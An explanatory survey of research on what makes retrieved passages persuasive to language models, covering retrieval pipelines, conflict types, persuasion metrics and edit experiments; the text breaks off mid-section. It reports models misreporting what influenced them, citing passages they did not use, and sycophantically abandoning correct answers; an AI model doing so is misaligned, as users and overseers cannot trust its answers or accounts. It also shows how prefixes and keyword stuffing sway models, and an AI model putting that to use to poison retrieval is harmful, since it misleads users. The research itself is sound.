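# Which textual features make retrieved evidence convincing to language models

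## What a language model does with the passages it is given

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training fixes its prior knowledge, which is whatever it would answer without being given a passage. That knowledge can be wrong or out of date, and it contains nothing about yesterday's news or a client's files. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages of text and adds them to the model's input before it answers. In their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call retrieval the default way to supply what training left out.

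The fetched passages often disagree. The model still has to produce an answer, so something in the text or in the model leads it to favour one passage over another. The question "is aspartame linked to cancer?" can show where in the process this happens. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener. The question comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, for which Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that argue both sides.

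### From the question to the answer

The search engine rarely receives the question as the user typed it. Wan and colleagues had a model turn each question into two opposing statements, then took the top 20 Google results for each. For example, "Is aspartame safe?" became "Aspartame is safe. Aspartame isn't harmful." and a statement of the opposite view. Searching for the statement that aspartame is safe also returned pages that call it dangerous, so they needed two more models to label which side each page took.

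Commercial engines also rewrite questions. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches. ChatGPT's model wrote about four keyword queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. Its queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. The engines therefore match pages against wording that neither the user nor the page's author sees.

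Next the system cuts the pages into passages. The simplest method is to slide a window of fixed length down the page, which is fast but can break off in the middle of a thought, as Tang and colleagues point out. Wan and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), started a new window every 256 tokens, and kept only the best window from each page. The resulting passages averaged 365 words. An important caveat near the bottom of a page on aspartame may therefore never reach the model.

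Most systems pick the best window by using embeddings to measure how well each passage fits the question. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The system embeds the question and every passage, then scores each passage by the dot product of its list and the question's list (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers) or by the cosine of the angle between them.

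The small embedding model in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) turns each passage into a list of 384 numbers, which is used to score how similar the passage is in meaning to the question. An older family of methods scores the words that the question and passage share, so it misses paraphrases. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking followed similarity of meaning more closely than shared words, though neither explained much of the order (rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.08). Neither score measures whether a passage is true. A page that says aspartame causes cancer and a page that says it does not both score well, because both are about aspartame and cancer.

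The system then adds the surviving passages to the model's input, along with the question and instructions. In the aspartame case, Wan and colleagues supplied two passages, one for each answer, then told the model to use only the information in them. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence of tokens.

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can look at only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" gets 0.20. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives "Yes" 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. A passage that raises this figure from 0.6 to 0.9 has had an effect, even though the printed answer is "Yes" both times. For GPT-4 and an early Claude model, Wan and colleagues used only the printed answer. Convincingness is how far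 a passage moves the answer towards the one it supports. A common summary of it is the win rate, the share of pairings with opposing passages in which the model gives this passage's answer.

By 2026 this fixed sequence was one of several arrangements. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic systems, the model decides as it goes whether to search, what to search for and how often. With recent versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude models can also write code that filters the results before they enter the input. A model's preferences may therefore affect the earlier stages of searching and filtering, which an experiment with two ready-made passages does not test.

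### Two kinds of conflict

One of the aspartame passages, from the website Medical News Today, reports a large observational study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. It quotes a biology professor, not involved in the study, who sees strong evidence of harm in animal studies. Wan and colleagues count the other passage, a Reuters article from June 2023, as a "No". Its opening suggests a "Yes", because it reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency is about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, but most of the rest is objections. Two industry associations attack the agency's review, and the article adds that an earlier French study (probably the one in the Medical News Today piece) could not prove that aspartame was the cause.

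A model that reads both passages faces what *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls an inter-context conflict, which is a conflict between passages. If the model had received only the Medical News Today passage, and its training had inclined it to say that aspartame is safe, it would have faced a context-memory conflict, which is between a passage and the model's prior knowledge. The paper also describes a third kind, in which a model contradicts itself when someone rewords the question, but that kind involves no passage.

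Conflicts between passages reveal more about what makes a passage convincing than conflicts between a passage and the model's prior knowledge. If the model reads the Medical News Today passage and still answers "No", the passage may have been weak or the prior knowledge may have been strong, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Another model with different training might readily accept the same passage, which is why Xu and colleagues advise choosing test questions to suit what each model already knows. When two passages conflict, the model receives both in the same way and cannot agree with both.

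A model's prior knowledge also affects which passage it believes. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found that models readily accept outside evidence that contradicts their memory if it is coherent and convincing. But when some of the evidence agreed with their memory, the models showed a strong bias towards it. If a model chose the Reuters article once, that would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of its writing, because the article might have agreed with what the model already remembered.

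Experimenters can separate a passage's effect from the model's prior knowledge in two ways. One is a counterfactual edit, which changes only one feature of one passage. Prior knowledge is the same before and after, so a shift in the answer comes from the edit. The other is to ask about things no model has prior knowledge of. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a date of birth. They showed every pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever table came first.

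Tests that use artificial passages are less realistic than tests that use retrieved ones. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) gathered 5,490 pairings of a real fact-checked claim with a passage about it, most of them fetched by web search. Half of the automatically retrieved passages did not clearly support or refute the claim, or contained too little information to settle it. Conflicts with the model's prior knowledge were also less frequent than in artificial tests, but not rare. For one Llama model, 58% of the passages that supported a claim contradicted what it would have answered unaided, compared with 97% in a popular synthetic collection.

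Pages that seem to disagree can also both be right. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page in Wan and colleagues' collection refers to Old World species and another to American ones. When one side is wrong, models often fail to notice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, mixed plausible misinformation with sound evidence and asked models for the correct answer. GPT-5 got 61.5% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

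### Retrieved, cited, believed

Three things can happen to a web page that blames aspartame for cancer. The search can retrieve it and give the model some of its text. The model can cite it in the answer, with a link the user may follow. The model can also believe it, which here means adopting the page's answer and telling the user that aspartame is linked to cancer.

In Chen and Koudas's recordings, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own search results, so a page the search misses has no chance of being cited. But in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named it either, so the brand probably came from the model's memory.

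A citation is poor evidence that the model relied on the cited page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers from what it learned in training, and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct even though the model didn't use the document to produce the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a few copied words can move a model's citation to a different passage. They had a small open model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's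 plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. This kind of switch happened for 9% to 15% of the statements tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set drawn from other web pages.

Researchers who study live search engines cannot run that sort of test, so they estimate a page's influence from the finished answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, score each cited page on how early and how often the answer refers to it and how much wording the two share. Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited 16 sources per question and ChatGPT about 7, but the average page that ChatGPT cited scored roughly four times as high. A high score does not mean that the answer accepts the page's claim. An answer could spend a paragraph on the 13% figure from Medical News Today, link to the article, and conclude that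 the evidence does not show a danger. Experiments on convincingness avoid this ambiguity by fixing which passages the model reads and recording only which passage's answer it gives.

### Relevance and reliability

Relevance is how closely a passage matches the question in words or meaning, whether or not it is true. Reliability is whether the passage deserves trust. A passage can easily have one without the other, as two invented passages on aspartame show.

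> **Forum passage.** Is aspartame linked to cancer? Yes! Aspartame is linked to cancer and your doctor won't tell you. My neighbour drank diet cola every single day, and look what happened to him.

> **Cohort passage.** Intake of the additive E951 was not associated with tumour incidence in 48,000 adults followed for eleven years (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.09). The investigators adjusted for age, smoking and body weight, and registered their protocol in advance.

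The forum passage repeats the question word for word, and its only evidence is one neighbour. The cohort passage describes a large study in which people who consumed more of the sweetener developed tumours at almost the same rate as everyone else (a hazard ratio of 1 means no difference). But it contains none of the words "aspartame", "linked" or "cancer", so a search that counts shared words would miss it. An embedding model might retrieve it if the model has learned that E951 is the European code for aspartame and that tumours are related to cancer.

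A careful reader would trust the cohort study well ahead of the neighbour if the study existed, but it does not, and the passage took no longer to write than the forum post. The sample size, confidence interval and registered protocol are reliability cues, features that readers take as a sign that a text can be trusted. Other cues include references, a neutral tone and the name of a known institution. These cues often accompany reliability but do not guarantee it. Hagström and colleagues paid annotators to judge whether each passage was relevant and which side it took. They marked unreliable sources separately, using published lists of questionable websites, though the lists were no help for 26% of the passages.

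A person who opens the two pages in a browser can use the site's design, its address and the date at the top to help decide whether to trust it. Much of this is removed before a model reads the page. Wan and colleagues ran each page through a program that keeps only the running text, and they did not separately supply the address, publication date or headings. Without these, the Reuters article is hard to tell from a copy of it on an unknown blog. The missing date can matter as much as the missing name. Their collection includes one page on which Florida panthers are dying out and another on which they are recovering, and the obvious way to reconcile the two is to check which is newer. Only the information the author wrote into the sentences remains, such as the professor's affiliation in the Medical News Today piece.

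Deployed systems can give a model more than the text of a passage. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns each page's address, its title and an indication of its age, so a system built on it has some of the information that the experiments removed. Experiments with bare text therefore tested the effect of wording, and they don't show how much more convincing a familiar address would have made a passage.

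## How convincingness is measured

To measure which of two opposing passages is more convincing to a model, an experimenter has to convert the model's answers into a number. Common measures can disagree on which passage that is, because some use only the printed answer and others use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

### Win rate

Wan and colleagues set each passage against others that answer the same question the opposite way. For a passage p that supports "Yes" on question q, the win rate is

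> WR(p, q) = average over opposing passages p′ of 1[f(p, p′, q) = Yes]

where f(p, p′, q) is the model's answer after reading both passages, and the bracket counts 1 for a "Yes" and 0 for a "No". They ran every pairing in both orders and kept only passages with at least five opponents. Suppose the Medical News Today article on aspartame meets five articles that deny a link with cancer. Two orders make ten trials, and if the model answers "Yes" in seven of them, the win rate is 7/10 = 0.7.

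A passage's win rate depends on its opponents. An article that wins seven of ten trials against press releases might win only two of ten against large cohort studies. The rate is also imprecise because each passage has few trials. In the runs with Llama 2, passages had 6.5 opponents on average, or about 13 trials. Even if ten trials were independent, seven wins would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, so averages over hundreds of passages are more reliable than any single passage's score. The win rate also doesn't reflect the margin of each win. A passage arguing for "Yes" gets a perfect score whether the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 in all ten trials.

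Testing each pair of passages in both orders keeps position from favouring either side. But if a model always gives the first passage's answer, every passage gets a win rate of exactly 0.5, which makes them all seem equally convincing. A general bias towards "Yes" is harder to remove because it raises the win rate of every passage supporting that answer. When Wan and colleagues looked for features that correlate with high win rates, they balanced the data so that each answer had as many convincing passages as unconvincing ones. They also paired each passage with a dummy page reading "This website has no text" and dropped the passage if the model's answer did not match the passage's label. Their win rates therefore cover only passages whose labelled answer the model gave when there was no opposing passage.

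### Shifts in probability

A researcher who can read a model's probabilities can test one passage at a time, by comparing the answers before and after the model receives it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a persuasion score as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

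> persuasion score = sum over answers a of P(a | passage, question) × ln[ P(a | passage, question) / P(a | question) ]

The score is measured in nats, and a passage that doesn't change the model's answer probabilities scores 0. If a passage raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, and so lowers that of "No" from 0.4 to 0.1, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

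This measures the size of the change but not its direction. If the model starts evenly split between "Yes" and "No", a passage that raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.8 and one that lowers it to 0.2 both score 0.193. An argument for "Yes" that was bad enough to push the model towards "No" would therefore count as persuasive. Du and colleagues checked their score on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, by testing whether passages that persuaded the model scored higher than passages that left its answer unchanged. They did for 59% of 122 topics when the questions were open, but for only 34% when the questions were yes-or-no. One suspected cause is that single words affect the answer. For example, a passage containing "not" may make "No" more likely whatever the passage asserts.

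Some of the change in a model's answers after it reads a passage may have nothing to do with what the passage says. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which an unrelated passage made models abandon what they had learned in training over 60% of the time. A before-and-after score therefore needs a neutral passage as a control, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of adding any text.

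Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, restored the direction by adding a target, usually the answer that the passage supports. Their targeted persuasion score uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability like earth to be moved from one pile to another. The experimenter sets a price for moving a unit of probability between any two answers, and the distance W is the cheapest total bill for turning one distribution into the other:

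> targeted persuasion score = W(answers without the passage, target) − W(answers with the passage, target)

A positive score means that the passage brought the model closer to the target. The simplest version assigns a weight of 1 to moving probability onto the target answer and 0 to any other move. The distance is then 1 − P(target), so the score is the change in the target's probability, which is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the aspartame case. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

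Measuring the distance between answers is useful when some wrong answers are nearer the target than others. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, the target is 9, and the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9. Without a review, the model puts all its probability on 4, at a distance of 5/9 from the target. A favourable review moves it all to 7, at a distance of 2/9, so the score is 5/9 − 2/9 = 3/9, or about 0.33. The simple version, which counts only the change in the target's probability, would give 0 because the probability of a 9 has not changed. For answers in words, Nguyen and colleagues use embeddings to set the distance by how different the answers are in meaning.

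They also moved one hostile review to different positions among nine favourable ones. Its position clearly affected the targeted score but not the ratings the model printed. The method needs a finite list of possible answers, which an essay-length reply does not have. In practice, both groups looked only at the probabilities of the next token. If a passage moves a model from "New York" to "New Delhi", the score may barely change because both answers begin with the token "New".

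Hagström and colleagues work with fact-checked claims, for which a model can answer "True", "False" or "None". They object that a change in the overall distribution need not be a change in the direction of the evidence, and that raw differences between model outputs are hard to compare. Their score of accumulated context usage, or ACU, divides each change by the most it could have been:

> if the probability of answer t rises: Δ(t) = (new − old) / (1 − old)
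>
> if it falls: Δ(t) = (new − old) / old
>
> ACU = average over the three answers of D(t) × Δ(t)

D(t) is 1 for the answer that the evidence favours and −1 for the other two. For example, evidence that supports a claim might raise the probability of "True" from 0.30 to 0.65, so Δ is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. If the probability of "False" falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and that of "None" from 0.20 to 0.10, Δ is −0.5 for each. Multiplying each Δ by D(t) and averaging the results gives an ACU of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

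A negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. The scale is not symmetrical. If annotators had marked the same passage as refuting the claim, the same shift would score (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = −0.17, because a fall in "None" raises the score under either label. Dividing each change by the largest change possible also gives tiny probabilities a lot of weight. A fall in "None" from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall in "False" from 0.50 to 0.25.

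The table compares the measures on two passages that both argue for "Yes", shown to a model that starts with "Yes" at 0.6.

| Measure | Passage that moves "Yes" to 0.9 | Passage that moves "Yes" to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed answer | stays "Yes" | changes to "No" |
| Persuasion score | 0.23 nats | 0.18 nats |
| Targeted persuasion score, target "Yes" | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| ACU, with two answers instead of three | +0.75 | −0.50 |

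The better passage had no effect when judged only by the printed answer. The passage that backfired had nearly as high a persuasion score as the one that worked.

### Flip rate

Many experiments add a single misleading cue, such as a line attributing a wrong answer to an expert, instead of a whole passage. They usually report a flip rate, which is the share of the model's initially correct answers that become wrong when the cue is added. Unlike the win rate, the flip rate requires questions with a known right answer.

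The measured effect of a cue depends on how answers are counted. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a cue then names one wrong option for each question. Of the 60 correct answers, 15 switch to the named option and 3 switch to another wrong option. The flip rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong, is 18/60 = 30%. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, count only answers that follow the cue, which here gives 15/60 = 25%. Now suppose that among the 40 questions the model got wrong, it had already chosen the named option on 10 and moves to it on 7 more. The raw share of all answers that match the cue is then 32%, but this includes the 10% that matched before the cue was given. Subtracting those, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends, leaves an increase of 22 percentage points.

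Counting how often a model's answers match a misleading cue can overstate how often the cue changed them. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) found that GPT-5.4's answers matched a misleading cue 21.4% of the time, but the model switched to the cued option on only 10.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Some of those switches may have happened without the cue. The study used a harmless filler sentence as a control but did not report how often it made a model switch to the same wrong option.

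Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a user objected to the model's answer, and compared each replay with a copy that omitted only the objection. They tested eleven recent commercial models. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even without the objection. A user's objection puts a different kind of pressure on a model than a retrieved passage does, but studies of either need a matched control.

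One study found that objections had far more effect on questions where the model was already undecided, with a difference of about 40 percentage points on moral questions. A flip rate therefore depends on how many hard questions the test contains. It also measures only harm, because it counts only correct answers that the model abandons. A model that ignored every passage would have a perfect flip rate of zero but be useless for retrieval. When a user stated the opposite opinion on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. To distinguish these two behaviors, a test must also count how many wrong answers the model corrects.

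### Asking the model

It would be easier to ask a model which passages convince it. Wan and colleagues tried this by showing models one web page at a time and asking them to rate the source's credibility from one to five. They weighted each rating by the probability the model assigned to it, so a model that gave "three" a probability of 0.1, "four" 0.6 and "five" 0.3 would score the page 4.2. Without examples, the models rated nearly every page highly, so the prompt included examples of a "one" and a "five" from a study of human judgements. Even then, the ratings barely correlated with the win rates.

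This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. The prompt asked about credibility, not persuasiveness, and left out the question the page was meant to answer. A page can be credible and still say little about whether aspartame causes cancer. If win rates depend mainly on how well a page fits the question, a rating made without the question could hardly predict them. The test does show that credibility ratings cannot replace measurements of behaviour. Schuster and colleagues found the same with named sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but had followed the other more.

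*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents, about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions across 95 subject areas. Naphade gathered the documents from the web and had models label them much as Wan and colleagues had done, then kept only the questions with at least one document on each side. The labelling models rated three quarters of the documents as weak evidence.

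To find the document that mattered most, Naphade removed one at a time:

> decisive document = the document j with the largest | P(Yes | all documents except j) − P(Yes | all documents) |

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 with all documents present, 0.55 without document 3, and between 0.66 and 0.73 when any other single document is removed, then document 3 has the most impact. For each of 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, which document would have the most impact if removed. The model named the right one 26% of the time. Guessing among about nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model's reports carried some information.

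Some of those errors may come from how influence was measured. Naphade reports that the full set of documents moved this model's probability of "Yes" by only 0.0074 on average. If that is right, removing one document often changed almost nothing, and the "decisive" one may have had only slightly more effect than the rest. The published prompts also have the model write its probabilities as numbers, so the measure of true influence seems to rest partly on self-report.

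Naphade also tested whether step-by-step reasoning changes the model's verdict. It moved the answer probabilities by less than half a percentage point, which Naphade interprets as the model justifying a choice it had already made. But Naphade asked the model to reason only after it had given its first answer. Huang and Zhang found that models are more likely to give an answer that is already in the conversation, so this order could explain much of the result. The result is also weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

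Newer models are not much better at reporting what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present and at most once in four tries without it. Each model had to end its reply by naming what it had relied on. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions, but also 23% of those that had made no difference. Its average accuracy on the two groups was (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, the highest of any model. The lowest was 0.50, the same as guessing. Most of the other models did not mention the suggestions that had influenced them.

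Training can make models better at reporting whether a passage affected their answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on answers the models had generated, with the closing statement corrected to match the removal test, which raised the models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training covered retrieved passages and other kinds of information. Without such training, the only dependable way to learn whether a passage affected an answer is to remove the passage and ask again.

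### Forced answers, closed books and invented facts

The measures also depend on the format of the test. Most of the experiments require a "Yes" or "No" answer, which makes scoring easy but rules out the qualified answer that many contested questions deserve. A model that would have told a user that the evidence on aspartame is mixed has to choose, and even a slight preference counts as a win for one passage. The format also introduces biases. Huang and Zhang asked for the same moral verdict in two ways, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", and found that pressure from a user often pushed models towards "no" under both wordings, by as much as 26 points. An experiment with only one wording would have counted part of that shift as a change in moral judgment.

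*CLADE* (2026) tested models on identifying diseases from a page and found them more cautious when they had to write the name than when they could pick it from a list. Even when the page named the disease, they wrote it only 20% to 25% of the time. Results from the two formats are therefore not comparable, and a passage that leads a model to choose an answer from a list may not lead it to commit to any answer in an ordinary reply.

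Wan and colleagues and Naphade both told their models to use only the supplied text, which also limits what their results show. A model may not follow this instruction fully, but to the extent that it does, it has to set aside things a careful reader would use, such as the implausibility of a claim or a trade association's interest in the answer. *Task Matters* (2025) points out that tasks differ in how much prior knowledge they need. For example, copying from a text needs very little, while a literature review has to combine the text with prior knowledge. An instruction to use only the text makes the task more like copying, so the results may overstate how easily the same passage would sway a search assistant that is allowed to reject it.

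Using invented facts is another way to keep prior knowledge out, because the model has learned nothing about fictional people and places that could conflict with the passage. But this can make passages look more convincing than they would be otherwise. Du and colleagues found that, with open questions, passages moved answers about made-up names significantly more than answers about real ones on 73 of 122 topics. Effects measured on fictional people are therefore likely to be smaller when the question is about someone the model has read about.

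When the experimenter instead asserts something false about a real person or place, the model may reject it for being false, whatever its style. *CUB* (2025) found that the better a model remembered the true fact, the less it followed a synthetic statement that contradicted it. The form of the falsehood also matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models were much less likely to accept a terse false statement, but the difference nearly vanished when the same kind of falsehood appeared in a coherent passage. A test built from one-line falsehoods would therefore greatly overstate how often such a model rejects falsehoods in a well-written web page. Hagström and colleagues saw a similar gap in their scores, with models often moving away from refuting evidence in the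 synthetic collections but rarely doing so with real pages.

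## Relevance and word overlap with the question

The two aspartame articles come from ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan and colleagues built to find out which features of a web page make models adopt its answer. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions in 191 subject areas, from oncology to ufology. They wanted questions with clear wording and disputed answers, such as "Do older people need less sleep?" and "Are electric cars really green?".

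Wan and colleagues kept a page from the Google results only if GPT-4 and an early Claude model agreed on which side it took. They used an embedding model, TAS-B, to pick the highest-scoring window of text from each page, and dropped the page if that score was below a fixed threshold. This left 2,208 passages on 238 questions for the tests with Llama 2, of which 912 had enough opposing passages to calculate a win rate. Commercial web addresses outnumbered government and university ones 527 to 116.

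### Features that go with a high win rate

Wan and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023: GPT-4, Claude Instant, and three open models with 13 billion parameters each (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM). They compared each passage's win rate with six features:

- readability, computed from the length of its sentences and words
- the number of different words in it
- how positive its tone is, as estimated by another model
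- perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model predicts the text (ordinary, fluent prose scores low)
- the longest run of words it shares with the question
- the similarity of its TAS-B embedding to the question's

Embedding similarity to the question correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4, and word sequences shared with the question correlated more weakly. Tone and perplexity had small effects that varied by model. Readability and vocabulary did not correlate with win rate in any model.

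The GPT-4 exception is based on only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. In a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level, so GPT-4 may have shared the preference without the test detecting it. For the other four models, similarity mattered even among pages that were all on topic, since every passage had already ranked high on Google and passed the TAS-B threshold.

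But a correlation can't show that similarity was the cause. A page that closely matches the question probably also answers it directly, and the direct answer could be the cause instead.

### Ten edits and a control

To test for causes, Wan and colleagues applied ten edits to the passages that argued for "Yes" and measured their win rates again. Claude Instant made eight of the edits from written instructions, and the other two inserted fixed text. Because any change to a passage might affect its win rate, the researchers compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

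For each edit, the table gives the average length of the longest run of words shared by the edited passage and the question. The last column gives the direction that Wan and colleagues report for the relevance edits (the first four) and the style edits (the other six).

| Edit | What changed | Longest shared run, in words | Win rate against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | "The following text is about the question:", then the question | 6.89 | higher |
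| Relevance rewrite | many keywords, and more emphasis on sentences that answer the question | 5.08 | higher |
| Single sentence | one new sentence that makes the answer obvious | 3.64 | higher |
| Keyword stuffing | new sentences containing keywords from the question | 2.47 | higher |
| More information | six new sentences on the general topic | 2.46 | similar or lower |
| Contact details | a made-up author's name and phone number | 2.41 | similar or lower |
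| Scientific references | mentions of scientific sources | 2.38 | similar or lower |
| Confident rewrite | clear, unambiguous sentences | 2.17 | similar or lower |
| Objective rewrite | a more neutral tone | 2.15 | similar or lower |
| Technical rewrite | technical language | 1.97 | similar or lower |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people value, such as references and a neutral tone. Their most striking example is the prefix, which raised the win rate substantially even though it added no evidence and left the rest of the page unchanged.

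### What else the edits changed

The style edits were a weak test of the qualities they are named after. For the "more information" edit, Claude had to write sentences that were unrelated to the question and would not influence the answer, which a careful reader would ignore too. For the references edit, Claude had to add scientific sources without altering the content, so the passage gained citations but no findings. Adding citations this way didn't help, but the edit didn't test whether a passage that reports an actual trial, with its size and outcome, would be more convincing than one that doesn't.

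Rewriting for tone can also make a passage's position less clear. In one of the published examples, the original text calls the desk telephone "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises readers to use it to check strange requests. The "objective" version omits the advice and keeps only the claim that landlines "may offer more secure communication". If the question were whether landlines are safer, the rewrite would be calmer in tone but would also support "Yes" less strongly.

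The rewrites also lost some of the question's wording. Passages with an added phone number shared 2.41 words with the question on average, which should be close to the figure for untouched passages because that edit hardly affects the overlap. Objective rewriting lowered the average to 2.15 and technical rewriting to 1.97. These drops are small, but they would hurt the passages if relevance matters as much as Wan and colleagues believe. The loss of relevance could have cancelled out a benefit from neutral tone, leaving no visible effect. Rewriting the passages while keeping every word they share with the question would have avoided this problem.

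Some of the relevance edits also state the answer, which makes their effect hard to interpret. If the question is whether producing bottled water uses more water than the bottle contains, the single-sentence edit might add a statement that it does. This raises the overlap with the question, but it also makes the passage assert an answer it may have only implied. The relevance rewrite has the same problem because it emphasises the sentences that answer the question. Keyword stuffing may also have this problem. Its longest run of words shared with the question was almost the same length as that of the "more information" edit (2.47 and 2.46 words), yet only keyword stuffing raised the win rate. Either scattered keywords are enough to raise it, or some of the new sentences restated the answer.

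The prefix avoids this problem but has another, because Wan and colleagues edited only "Yes" passages. A prefix about whether aspartame is linked to cancer repeats the words "aspartame linked to cancer" in the input, and those words may make "Yes" more likely wherever they appear. That effect would look the same as the "Yes" passage becoming more convincing, and the "Thanks for reading!" control would not reveal the mistake. Adding the same prefix to the Reuters article, which argues for "No", would distinguish the two explanations. If relevance makes a passage more convincing, "No" should become more likely.

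An experiment could separate relevance from explicitness by varying them independently. Here are four possible opening sentences for a passage that blames aspartame for cancer:

| | Answer not stated | Answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the question's words** | This text concerns a food additive. | The additive E951 raises the risk of tumours. |
| **With the question's words** | This text is about whether aspartame is linked to cancer. | Aspartame is linked to cancer. |

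Suppose the win rates are 0.50 and 0.62 in the top row, and 0.56 and 0.70 in the bottom row. Stating the answer then adds 0.12 and 0.14, or 0.13 on average. Using the question's words adds 0.06 and 0.08, or 0.07 on average. The experimenter would repeat this with "No" passages, and add a prefix about an unrelated question to check that the prefix's content matters.

### Real claims and unedited passages

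Hagström and colleagues looked for the same preferences in unedited text. Their dataset, DRUID, starts from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, on subjects including American politics, health and Sri Lankan news. Each claim comes with up to five passages, one of which is the fact-checker's own summary. The others are the best-ranked paragraphs from the top 20 results on Google and on Bing. Two annotators judged each of the 5,490 claim-passage pairs, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

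They gave the pairs to two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the older Pythia with 6.9 billion, and correlated features of each passage with ACU, their score for how far the passage moved the model in the direction it supports. No single feature predicted ACU well. Word overlap with the claim and references to outside sources both had low correlations with it, and the correlation for hedges was little higher. Length mattered a little, as Llama was less likely to follow a long passage that refuted a claim.

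The type of source was a better predictor. Both models were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect this is because articles on such sites address the claim directly, get to the point and give several arguments. Schuster and colleagues found, using invented sources, that the publisher's name alone can sway a model, but the category "fact-checking site" combines the name with the writing style and with the fact that the articles were commissioned to judge that specific claim.

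A passage can repeat a claim almost word for word and still make a model less likely to judge it true, as in one of the failures that Hagström and colleagues publish. The claim is that carbon dioxide is building up faster than at any time in the last 50,000 years, and the passage describes the social media posts making this claim as accurate. Given the passage, Llama lowered its probability of "True" from 0.67 to 0.26. The passage also includes the question of what sparked the claim, a phrase familiar from debunking articles, and this may have misled the model. Hagström and colleagues picked this case because the result was bad, so it is not typical.

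### Can both results be right?

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured similarity. The strong correlation in ConflictingQA was for embeddings, which compare meaning. DRUID's measures count words, and one of them is the Jaccard similarity:

> Jaccard similarity = number of different words found in both texts / number of different words found in either text

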